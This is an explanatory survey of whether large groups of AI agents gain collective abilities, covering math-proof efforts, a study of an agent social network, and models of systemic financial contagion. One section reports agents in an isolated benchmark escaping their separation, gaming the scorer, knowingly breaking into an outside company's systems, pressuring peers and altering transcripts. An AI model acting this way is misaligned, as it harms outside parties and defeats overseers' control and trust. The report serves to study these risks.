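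Training can also raise a group's performance above pass@n without adding agents. In one study, He and colleagues gave groups of four 9-billion-parameter agents problems whose facts were split among them, and kept the messages that passed an automatic check, such as whether an agent had written down all its private facts. They trained the model on those messages, without human-labelled answers, and then repeated the process with the new model.

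The untrained group scored 25 points below the pass@n of independent agents based on the original model. The first trained generation scored 3 points below that baseline, and the second scored 16 points above it. A control group trained on messages from the untrained model, instead of the first generation, stayed 3 points below. Agents barely improved at answering alone, so most of the gain came from sharing information better.

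On three other benchmarks, successive generations kept improving for four to six rounds. On one of these, which involved planning how to stack blocks, the group's score rose from 61% to 95%. It is unclear how much the group contributed to this gain, because individual agents also improved a great deal and the researchers did not compare the group with agents trained separately on that task. They did make that comparison on HiddenBench-style tasks, where groups trained together did much better than agents trained alone.

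### A puzzle with six facts

A real threshold in group size is most likely in tasks where the necessary facts are split among agents. If no agent can get more than its own share, a group cannot solve the task until its members together hold all the necessary facts.

Suppose six agents each know one random number between 0 and 999,999, and the code to a safe is the last six digits of the six numbers' sum. Five agents that share their numbers have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code, the same as somebody who knows none of the numbers, because the missing number could turn their total into any code. When the sixth agent shares its number, the chance becomes 100%.

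More computing does not remove this threshold, because five agents can only guess the answer, however long they run. Independent attempts hardly help either. By the bound on pass@n, a thousand agents that each know one number and make one guess have at most a 0.1% chance that any of them is right. This task requires all six agents and a way for them to communicate, whereas one agent with enough time could do the whole ten-part job described at the start of this reference.

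The jump is sharp only because every new agent brings a different number. If each agent instead knows one of the six numbers at random, some will duplicate what others know:

| Agents | Chance of opening the safe if each brings a different number | Chance if each brings one of the six at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | one in a million | one in a million |
| 6 | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | – | 27% |
| 15 | – | 64% |
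| 20 | – | 85% |
| 30 | – | 97% |

The right-hand column shows a crossover, a gradual rise spread over about 25 agents. Such a rise is more likely than a jump when nobody controls which agents join a group or what they know.

Many tasks also have facts that are useful on their own. If each agent knew one digit of the code, four agents would have a 1% chance of guessing it and five would have a 10% chance, so every new member would help. HiddenBench is less strict still, since agents that know only some of the facts are sometimes right. He and colleagues used four agents in all their HiddenBench groups, so their results show the value of pooling facts but not how accuracy changes as agents join.

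A group that holds all the facts can still fail if messages are lost or garbled. If one agent collects the numbers and each of the other five agents' messages has a 90% chance of reaching it intact, the group opens the safe 59% of the time. With 60 agents and 60 numbers, the chance would be 0.2%. So a task that needs more agents because it needs more facts also needs more reliable communication.

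The threshold of six depends on the task and on which agent knows which numbers, so it doesn't apply to groups of agents in general. Five agents are enough if one of them learns a second number, and an agent that learns all six can do the task alone. Anyone who knows which facts a task needs and which agents have them can work out the critical group size in advance, without a theory of how groups reorganise.

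### Tasks beyond one agent's context or access

A task may require more information than fits in one agent's context, or access that the agent doesn't have. He and colleagues studied something close to the first case with DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers are spread over many documents. Each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to open all the relevant documents. Four agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and scored 20%, which was not reliably better than pass@n. When the researchers assigned documents to three readers and had a fourth agent combine their findings, the group scored 93%, while pass@n was about 17%.

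The limit of 12 actions created this advantage. The researchers had selected questions that one agent could answer if it could open every relevant document. An agent whose context is too small can often read documents in turn and keep notes, which serve the same purpose as messages from other agents. A limited context makes a group necessary only if the notes would lose something essential, or if a deadline leaves too little time for one agent to read everything. In the second case, the critical size depends on the deadline, as it did for the groups that rebuilt pandoc.

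Limits on access are harder to overcome. If six companies each hold one necessary record and allow only their own agent to read it, a single agent can't do the job, however much time or memory it has. The minimum group size is the smallest number of agents whose combined permissions cover all six records. Such a threshold is more likely among agents that work for different owners than in a company that runs a thousand copies with the same permissions, since the extra copies add no access.

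The same reasoning applies to access controls inside one company. Giving each agent access to a single system limits what it can do alone, but agents that can forward what they read may together have everything they need for a task none of them was supposed to do. A security review that tests agents one at a time would miss this, as would testing any group that lacks one of the necessary permissions.

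## What has been observed in large deployments

Few experiments have used many more than a thousand agents, because large groups are expensive to run. Larger or less controlled groups have operated outside experiments, and three from 2026 are well documented. About 10,000 agents worked on a famous math problem, more than two million have joined a social network, and about 1,200 found one another during a test that was supposed to keep them apart.

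### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof describes a spinning vortex that starts from rest under a smooth force, then shrinks and stretches as it speeds up.

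OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, it assigned agents based on that model to all the open Millennium problems and several easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some Navier–Stokes groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that flows can break down.

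One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI had not expected this result. It then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

A group of about 10,000 agents running at the same time found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. That was 88 hours after the first agents started, but OpenAI moved agents over during that time, so the group may not have had 10,000 members throughout. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, needed another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

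### What else changed between 100 agents and 10,000

OpenAI changed several things besides the number of agents between these two results, so they don't establish that 100 agents were enough for Euler and that the harder problem needed 10,000.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes had the Euler proof in their prompts, so they started with a solution to a closely related problem. During the effort, OpenAI also switched them to a further-trained version of the model. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. Agents outside the group therefore influenced its work, and in that sense even "10,000" understates how many agents contributed.

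The larger group also had much more total working time. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would have put in 880,000. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Simon Willison calculated on his blog that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

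According to Quanta Magazine, the agents' proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The two had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force in their solution was not smooth. The remaining step was to make it smooth, as the Millennium problem requires.

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on the same step with help from several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, while Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different methods. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result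 than OpenAI's in November. Two people steering AI models can therefore do work at this level, although they may have been running many agents.

OpenAI's announcement does not give the sizes of the groups that failed. If several groups of 10,000 had tried Navier–Stokes and only one succeeded, or if a group of 500 had come close, that would greatly change what the result shows about size.

### Whether the agents needed to be linked

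The missing control is a set of agents with the same model, prompts and token budget but no messages between them. A single agent would not be a practical comparison, because at 40 tokens a second it would take about a hundred years to write 130 billion tokens. But OpenAI could have run 10,000 agents separately, or in a hundred groups of 100.

If 10,000 agents had shared the work equally, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, nearly all of the agents' output was their own work. For some kinds of proof, a few messages can still matter a great deal.

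Suppose a proof needs one rare idea, which each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding. Among ten thousand unlinked agents, at least one would find it 63% of the time, and exchanging messages would not raise that chance. Now suppose the proof needs two ideas, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one, independently of the other. An agent working alone finds both once in a million attempts. When agents share what they find, the group succeeds if one agent finds the first idea and another finds the second.

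| Agents | Chance of a proof if agents work separately | Chance if they share ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | practically 100% |

In this example, 10,000 linked agents have a collective capability that 10,000 separate agents lack, and the transition happens between a few hundred and a few thousand linked agents. The example assumes that somebody can recognise a useful idea before the proof is complete, which is often difficult in mathematics. The agents don't need to talk to one another, because a program that collected their ideas every few hours and sent them round would achieve much the same. OpenAI used Codex in roughly this way between groups.

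Nobody has published a breakdown of the Navier–Stokes proof that would show whether the successful argument combined discoveries from many agents or came mostly from one. The agents' messages might show which.

### 372 results, mostly from single agents

A month later, OpenAI released a much larger set of results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced 372 results that solve, or make substantial progress on, open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt, not from a group. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) also reports that most were produced this way.

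OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result. They point out that this rules out groups of 10,000 agents. One exception was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI said its standard procedure had not produced this result, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean the result needed far more computing.

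The Navier–Stokes calculation used 13 million tokens per agent, which is within the same range. In terms of computing, the September effort therefore resembled about 10,000 of the October runs running at once and exchanging messages.

The October results are strong evidence that important mathematics does not always require a large group. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and that the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rated most important. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics.

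But single agents did not succeed on most of the problems they tried. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI said the model attempted about 4,000, so about nine in ten produced no published result. The release does not show whether linked agents could have solved some of these, or whether more separate attempts would have been enough.

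The model may also have improved. OpenAI credits the October results to an internal frontier model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, which says the model was still in training. A single agent in October may therefore have been more capable than one in the September group. If so, a problem that needed many agents in September might have needed only one a month later, and any critical group size would soon be out of date.

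On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The article does not specify how many copies of Claude were running. A proof is evidence for or against a size threshold only if its discoverers also report the number of agents, how they were linked and how many tokens they used.

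### Two million agents on a social network

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write posts, comment, and vote. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the site, which then had more than two million agents, showed any collective intelligence. They defined this as a group doing better than its best member could alone, without a preset hierarchy or protocol.

The researchers added their own agents to Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members. These agents posted questions with known answers and did not steer the discussion that followed. The test had three tiers, and each lower tier covered something the tier above it requires.

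The top tier tested joint reasoning with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. The middle tier tested whether agents could combine information. A post contained a school arithmetic question, such as how many points a basketball player scored over four years, and other disguised agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. In the lowest tier, agents only had to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number in the thread.

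| Tier | Posts | Posts with no outside reply | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 threads reached the right answer (0.14%) |
| Combining information | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 correct replies |

When single models were given the exam questions directly, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. Moltbook scored 0.19%, even when a thread counted as correct if any comment in it contained the right answer.

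This gap exists mostly because only 35 of the 2,158 questions received any comments. On those 35, the threads as a whole got three right, while GPT-5.2 got five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 answered the same 35 questions again and got three right.

Li and colleagues had a model grade all 111 comments, and it rated 76.5% as superficial or irrelevant and only 3.6% as correct reasoning. Agents tended to praise a question or call it interesting without trying to answer it. To see whether the discussions contained useful hints, the researchers removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

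Results on the arithmetic questions suggest that the agents could have done better. Twelve comments attempted a solution, and 11 were correct. All 12 referred to facts in other comments. This shows that individual agents could read a thread and use what it contained. That is not a collective capability, because one agent that read the whole thread could do the job alone.

### Why so many agents achieved so little

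The number of members is a poor guide to how many agents affect a given piece of work. Any of the more than two million agents on Moltbook could in principle have read and replied to any exam question, but for nearly all the questions, only the agent that asked took part.

A discussion can sustain itself only if each message draws more than one reply on average, the same threshold as for links in percolation. If each message draws an average of m replies and m is below 1, an exchange averages 1/(1 − m) messages, including the first. Posts in the three tiers drew an average of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.34 outside comments. Even at 0.34, an exchange would average only about 1.5 messages.

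Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary posts across Moltbook, where threads were typically about one reply deep. Popular posts attracted more agents, averaging up to 9.8 repliers, but these agents mostly responded to the post and not to one another, so their comments were closer to separate attempts than to a discussion.

Adding members does not necessarily increase m, the average number of replies per post. If Moltbook doubled in size and the new agents behaved like the old ones, twice as many agents would be replying to twice as many posts, so m would stay the same. A site could grow this way from a thousand agents to a billion without its discussions ever becoming self-sustaining.

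The tests could not detect influence that left no reply, such as when an agent read a post, remembered it and acted on it elsewhere. They are good evidence that agents on Moltbook did not answer questions collectively, but ideas or habits could still have spread among them in this way.

The comparison with single models was also unfair, because the researchers asked the models to solve each problem but nobody asked Moltbook's agents to. Moltbook's agents used almost no tokens on the exam questions, whereas groups in the earlier experiments often used more than a single agent. The groups that pooled facts split among their members did well partly because every agent had been given the task.

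Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, but their results support this only for one site at one time. To find out whether size has any effect, they would need to run the same tests on smaller copies of Moltbook, or repeat them as the site grew. They could also keep the size fixed and instruct some agents to answer the questions, which would show whether agents are unable to answer or just don't try.

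### Agents that organised themselves during a test

Agents could talk to each other on Moltbook but rarely used it to work together. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI worked together even though they were not supposed to communicate.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, each in its own isolated environment. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake. Agents bypassed the safeguards that separated them, set up a shared message board, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. Baronchelli's essay on swarms begins with this incident.

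Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

One agent started the message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 of them joined the intrusion.

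Agents used the board differently as it grew. On the first evening, they often asked questions or requested help. Later they mostly shared information and ideas, and dozens or hundreds of them worked together on larger projects. In most of these projects, the agents were looking for a general way to get credit from the benchmark's automatic scorer for tasks that could not be solved honestly.

This one history does not show whether large projects appeared because there were more agents or because those agents had more to build on. There may be a critical size somewhere between 50 agents and several hundred, but as the group grew, the agents also had more time and could read everything that earlier members had posted. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the board did not grow only because its members attracted others.

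The intrusion's sudden growth was triggered early on 11 July, when one agent discovered a possible way forward. Another agent confirmed the discovery, and hundreds dropped other work to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period soon joined. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the intrusion as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. A larger group was more likely to include an agent that made such a discovery, but the discovery could also have come when the group was much smaller.

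By the morning of 12 July, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all those the investigators identified as main coordinators of the intrusion. The intrusion had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and activity related to it fell sharply.

### Division of labour and risks taken for the group

The agents divided up the work although OpenAI had not instructed them to cooperate. One became a major coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

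Even while the group's coordinator was active, other agents made about 90% of assignments. Members developed shared signals for claiming a resource, asking others to wait, or objecting to a plan. These signals sometimes failed, and some cooperation turned into conflict.

This is stronger evidence of self-organisation than the specialised roles in the thousand-agent programming groups, because those agents had instructions to divide the work. It is therefore also stronger evidence of emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. It does not show that this organisation required 1,200 agents, or even 100.

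Agents also ran experiments that could leave them unable to finish their own tasks but would give the others useful information even if the experiments failed. The coordinator often assigned a long-running agent to recruit volunteers. The recruiter looked for agents with little of their budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. In several cases, an agent's run crashed or ended, but the information reached the board.

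This could give a group an advantage over one agent. Suppose a job requires the results of five experiments, each of which ends the run of the agent that performs it. One agent can't complete the job because its run would end with the first experiment. Six agents can, with five to run the experiments and one to use the results. The job sets this minimum of six, as in the puzzle with six facts. One agent would be enough if it could restart after each experiment and read its earlier notes.

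Larger groups also find volunteers more easily. If agents start at different times and each is willing to take such a risk only in the last 5% of its run, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one willing agent at any given moment. For a group of 60, the chance is 95%. This chance rises smoothly with group size, so it would not create a threshold unless an experiment needed many volunteers at once.

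### How far the investigators' findings go

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even with very long runs. Their judgment is the most direct claim about any of the three deployments that a group gained a capability. They attribute many of the milestones to the agents' willingness to risk their own tasks. The group did not achieve everything it attempted, and several projects were unfinished when the period under investigation ended.

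Their judgement compares a group with one agent, so it is equally consistent with a threshold at two agents or at a thousand. Nobody ran a matching set of isolated agents with the same tasks and total budget. OpenAI's test included tens of thousands of agents that never joined the board, but these were not a proper control group, because the agents that found it had usually received impossible tasks and gone looking for another way to pass. The investigators' graphs and most of their analysis include only agents that joined the board.

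The evidence also has practical limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, far more than they could read closely in that time. They relied on AI to analyze much of this material, and OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits for it. The classifier that sorted messages by topic was especially unreliable at separating two of the main projects. The investigators also had to reconstruct message times, so the growth figures may be slightly off.

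The investigators also estimate that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although every alteration they saw was small. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators, who took no payment from the company, say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. These problems make exact counts uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for the main finding that hundreds of agents worked together.

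### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of size

| Deployment | Agents | How they were organised | Result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | In groups set up by OpenAI, with insights pooled between groups | A proof | Separate agents and smaller groups with the same model, prompts and tokens |
| Moltbook | More than 2 million | Free to post and reply, with no common task | Far below a single model | A smaller site, and agents instructed to answer |
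| Hugging Face incident | About 1,200 | By the agents themselves, with coordinators and recruiters | Milestones that one agent probably could not reach | Smaller boards, and isolated agents with the same tasks and budget |

The largest of these groups achieved the least. Differences in communication may explain this better than size, since the Navier–Stokes agents sent up to about 270 messages each in 88 hours, while the average exam question on Moltbook drew one comment for every 20 posts. But the groups also had different models, goals, tools and instructions, so these three cases can't establish that communication made the difference. None of them varied group size while keeping everything else the same.

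OpenAI could run such a comparison on 20 of the roughly 3,600 problems that produced no result in October. It could give each problem to 100 separate agents, then to ten groups of ten, then to one group of 100, always with the same model and 13 million tokens per agent. At the price Willison used, this would cost about $3.9 million, less than the Navier–Stokes effort at the same price. If the group of 100 solved problems that the separate agents and the groups of ten repeatedly failed to solve, that would be good evidence of a collective capability that depends on group size. Testing larger groups would then show whether that capability grows smoothly or appears at a particular size.

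## Models of failure spreading among businesses

Agents could harm many businesses at once even if large groups of them gain no new abilities. Systemic risk is the chance that many firms fail or suffer heavy losses together. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), the term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system.

### Three routes to widespread failure

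One way failure could spread among businesses is for a group of agents to gain an ability that works against many firms, such as a way into software the firms all use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked one company, but the harm would become systemic if agents could easily repeat such an attack elsewhere. Baronchelli describes how one agent might find a vulnerability, another turn it into a reusable technique, and a third apply it to a new target. This might require a group of a critical size, but a single agent might also be capable enough.

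Failures can also spread when agents working for different firms act alike or react to one another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents based on similar models and overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without their owners colluding. This doesn't require a threshold. When agents react to one another, there can be a threshold in how strongly they respond. For example, a wave of selling can keep growing only if, on average, each agent that sells prompts more than one other to sell, which is the same condition as for discussions on Moltbook. The number of agents matters only if it changes that average.

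Many firms might rely on the same model, which could fail, perhaps because of an outage or a bad update. The failure could affect all of them even if their agents never exchanged a message, so this kind of failure does not require a group of any minimum size.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives the standard list for finance, which is similar: contagion between institutions, exposure to a common shock, and imbalances, such as crowded investments, that build up and then unwind abruptly. Economists have detailed models of contagion, and the arithmetic of common shocks is simple.

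### Banks that lend to one another

When a bank cannot repay other banks, its lenders lose money and may fail too. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, adapted Watts's cascade model to this problem. They simulated 1,000 identical banks with random loans between them. Each bank had capital, which absorbs losses, equal to 4% of its assets. Loans to other banks made up 20% of its assets, split evenly among its borrowers.

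A bank with four borrowers has lent 5% of its assets to each, so it fails if one of them repays nothing. A bank with ten borrowers has lent only 2% to each, so it survives one default but not three.

In each run, Gai and Kapadia made one random bank fail and recorded whether more than 5% of all banks failed as a result. The chance of this peaked at about 80%, when banks had three or four borrowers on average. When the average was above eight, it happened in at most five of every 1,000 runs, but when it did, every bank failed. Extra links split the first loss among more banks, but they also expose the surviving banks to more of the later failures.

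Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". In a new version of their paper, published in 2010 after the financial crisis, they wrote that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have been taken as a reliable guide to the future.

Banks in the model can also cause one another to fail without any loans between them. In one version, failed banks sell their other assets, such as mortgages, and the price falls by 10% once a tenth of all such assets have been put up for sale. These assets make up 80% of a bank's total assets, so a 5% fall in their price wipes out the bank's capital, which is 4% of the total. Under the paper's pricing formula, the price falls that far once failed banks have sold just under 5% of all such assets. Trading agents in a shared market could affect one another through prices in the same way, even if they cannot send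 messages.

Gai and Kapadia assume that banks are the same size, that links are random, and that nobody changes their lending during the crisis. Real networks are less even. In simulations that *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes, unequal numbers of links made the failure of a random bank less dangerous and the failure of a hub more dangerous, as in Watts's model. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that the sparse, uneven networks typical of real banks are especially prone to contagion. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) shows that networks with the same average number of links can amplify a shock very differently.

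### Small losses and large ones

Dense links can protect banks from a small loss and spread a large one. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, worked out where the change occurs. In their model, each of n banks earns a and owes v to outsiders, such as depositors, who have first claim on its money. Each bank therefore normally has a − v to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. If the banks also owe one another enough, the critical loss is

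n(a − v),

which is the amount that all the banks together have to spare.

In one example, ten banks each earn 21, owe outsiders 20, owe other banks 20, and are owed 20 by other banks, so each has 1 to spare. The table compares a network in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others with a network split into two separate groups of five.

| Loss at one bank | Failures with all ten linked | Failures with two groups of five |
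|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 |

A loss of 8 leaves the bank 7 short, so its nine creditors in the larger network lose about 0.8 each and survive. A loss of 12 leaves it 11 short, so each creditor loses at least 1.2 and all nine fail.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the fully linked network goes from the most stable arrangement to the least stable once the loss passes the critical amount. It is then as fragile as a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. Splitting the network limits the number of failures but increases outsiders' losses. In the example with a loss of 12, outsiders lose 7 if the ten banks are split into two groups and 2 if all ten are linked.

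This model has a critical group size, but exceeding it makes the system safer. A loss of 12 brings down every bank in a fully linked network of 11 but only one bank in a network of 13, because 13 banks can together absorb more. This protection disappears if the total loss grows with the number of banks, as it would if one faulty AI model harmed them all.

The main results assume that the banks are the same size and have equal debts, that only one of them suffers a loss, and that a failing bank gets nothing for closing its long-term projects early. Acemoglu and colleagues later relax the last two assumptions. The results depend more on how debt works. A bank with money to spare absorbs a small loss and still pays in full, but passes on losses beyond that. If banks instead passed on a fixed fraction of every gain and loss, the ring would be as stable as any other network of equal banks.

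### A supply network that collapses

Firms also depend on one another for parts and services. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, studied firms that need several custom-made inputs. Their example is Airbus, which could not buy an A380 engine off the shelf and relied on one Rolls-Royce had designed for it.

Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Every link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x, independently of the others. A link can fail because of, for example, a late shipment or a misunderstood order. Let r be the share of firms that can operate.

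A supplier delivers if it can operate and its link works, which has probability xr. Both suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)², so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)². It needs both inputs, which gives

r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)².

This is the paper's general formula with two inputs and two suppliers. It always has the solution r = 0, in which no firm operates because none of its suppliers do. To look for others, let u = xr, the chance that a given supplier delivers. Then r = u²(2 − u)², and since x = u/r,

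x = 1 / (u(2 − u)²).

For u between 0 and 1, the denominator is largest at u = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. So firms can keep operating only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.84. At that value, each supplier delivers two-thirds of the time, a firm gets each input with probability 8/9, and the share of firms operating is (8/9)² = 64/81, or 79%. If x falls any further, the share drops to zero. Elliott and colleagues describe the same jump in this example, between zero and "more than 70 percent".

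The drop is this sharp only in infinitely deep supply chains. In the model, firms at the start of a chain need no custom inputs and always operate. Each further step applies the formula once. The table shows the share of firms that can operate at the end of chains of different lengths.

| Chance that a link works (x) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
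| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At x = 0.84, just below the threshold, a chain must be 47 steps long before fewer than half the firms at its end can operate. In a chain of five steps, the change is a gradual crossover, but it is still serious, because lowering x from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the share of firms that cannot operate from 3% to 26%.

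The control parameter is the reliability of links. The model has infinitely many firms, so the number of firms does not affect the collapse. Adding a third supplier for each input would lower the reliability threshold substantially, from about 0.84 to 0.65.

In an earlier draft, Elliott and colleagues describe two changes that remove the jump. If firms need only one custom input, with two possible suppliers, the share that can operate rises from zero without a jump once x passes 0.5, as the largest cluster does in percolation. If firms need two inputs but can choose among suppliers known to be operating, the share is (1 − (1 − x)²)², or 95% at x = 0.84. A firm that can quickly replace a failed AI service with a working one is closer to this safer case than one built around a single provider.

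Elliott and colleagues also explain why firms might end up near the threshold. Making links more reliable costs money, and firms spend too little on it because some of the benefit goes to their customers and their customers' customers. Under a range of conditions, competition leaves the whole network at the threshold, which a central planner would never choose. The published paper also finds that sharp drops still occur when products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have.

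AI could reduce the reliability of many links at once. If firms use agents based on the same model to place and check orders, an update that makes the agents slightly worse would lower x throughout the network. Links that rely on the same model could also fail together, contrary to the assumption that they fail independently. A second supplier is little help during an outage if it depends on the same model as the first.

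### One cause for many failures

A common shock doesn't need to spread. Consider 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. An average of ten fail per year, whether the failures are related or not. But the number in any one year can vary much more if they are. The standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two firms.

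| Firms | Average failures per year | Standard deviation, independent failures | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 | Standard deviation, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 32 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 3,147 | 9,950 |

If 1,000 firms share a single cause of failure, they all fail together about once in a hundred years, and none fail in the other years. The average is still ten failures per year.

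If firms fail independently, the total number of failures becomes more predictable as the number of firms grows. Its standard deviation falls from 31% of the average with 1,000 firms to 3% with 100,000. If failures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about three times the average however many firms there are. The formula has no threshold in either the number of firms or the correlation.

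A correlation of 0.1 can also describe very different risks. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and failures are unrelated except when a shared cause strikes. The correlation is about 0.1 whether that cause brings down all the firms once in a thousand years or about a third of them once in a hundred years. A regulator who knew only the correlation could not tell which event to prepare for.

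In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply this reasoning to agents that share a model. They show that the shared model sets a minimum level of systemic risk that adding agents can't reduce. They separately model failures that spread between agents, using a percolation threshold. Dividing agents into segments can limit this spread, but it doesn't remove the risk that comes from the shared model. They also find that agents' failures can become correlated without a common shock if agents defer to one another more under stress.

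Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove this minimum risk. Such a policy could increase the average number of failures, even as it makes it less likely that every firm fails at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use a model that has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail together. If half the firms switch to a second model with a 2% chance of failure, the average number of failures rises from 10 to 15 a year. If the two models fail independently, however, the chance that all 1,000 firms fail in the same year drops from 1% to 0.02%.

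A firm has little reason to choose the less reliable model, because it would bear the extra risk while everyone shared the benefit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better for each user than the alternatives.

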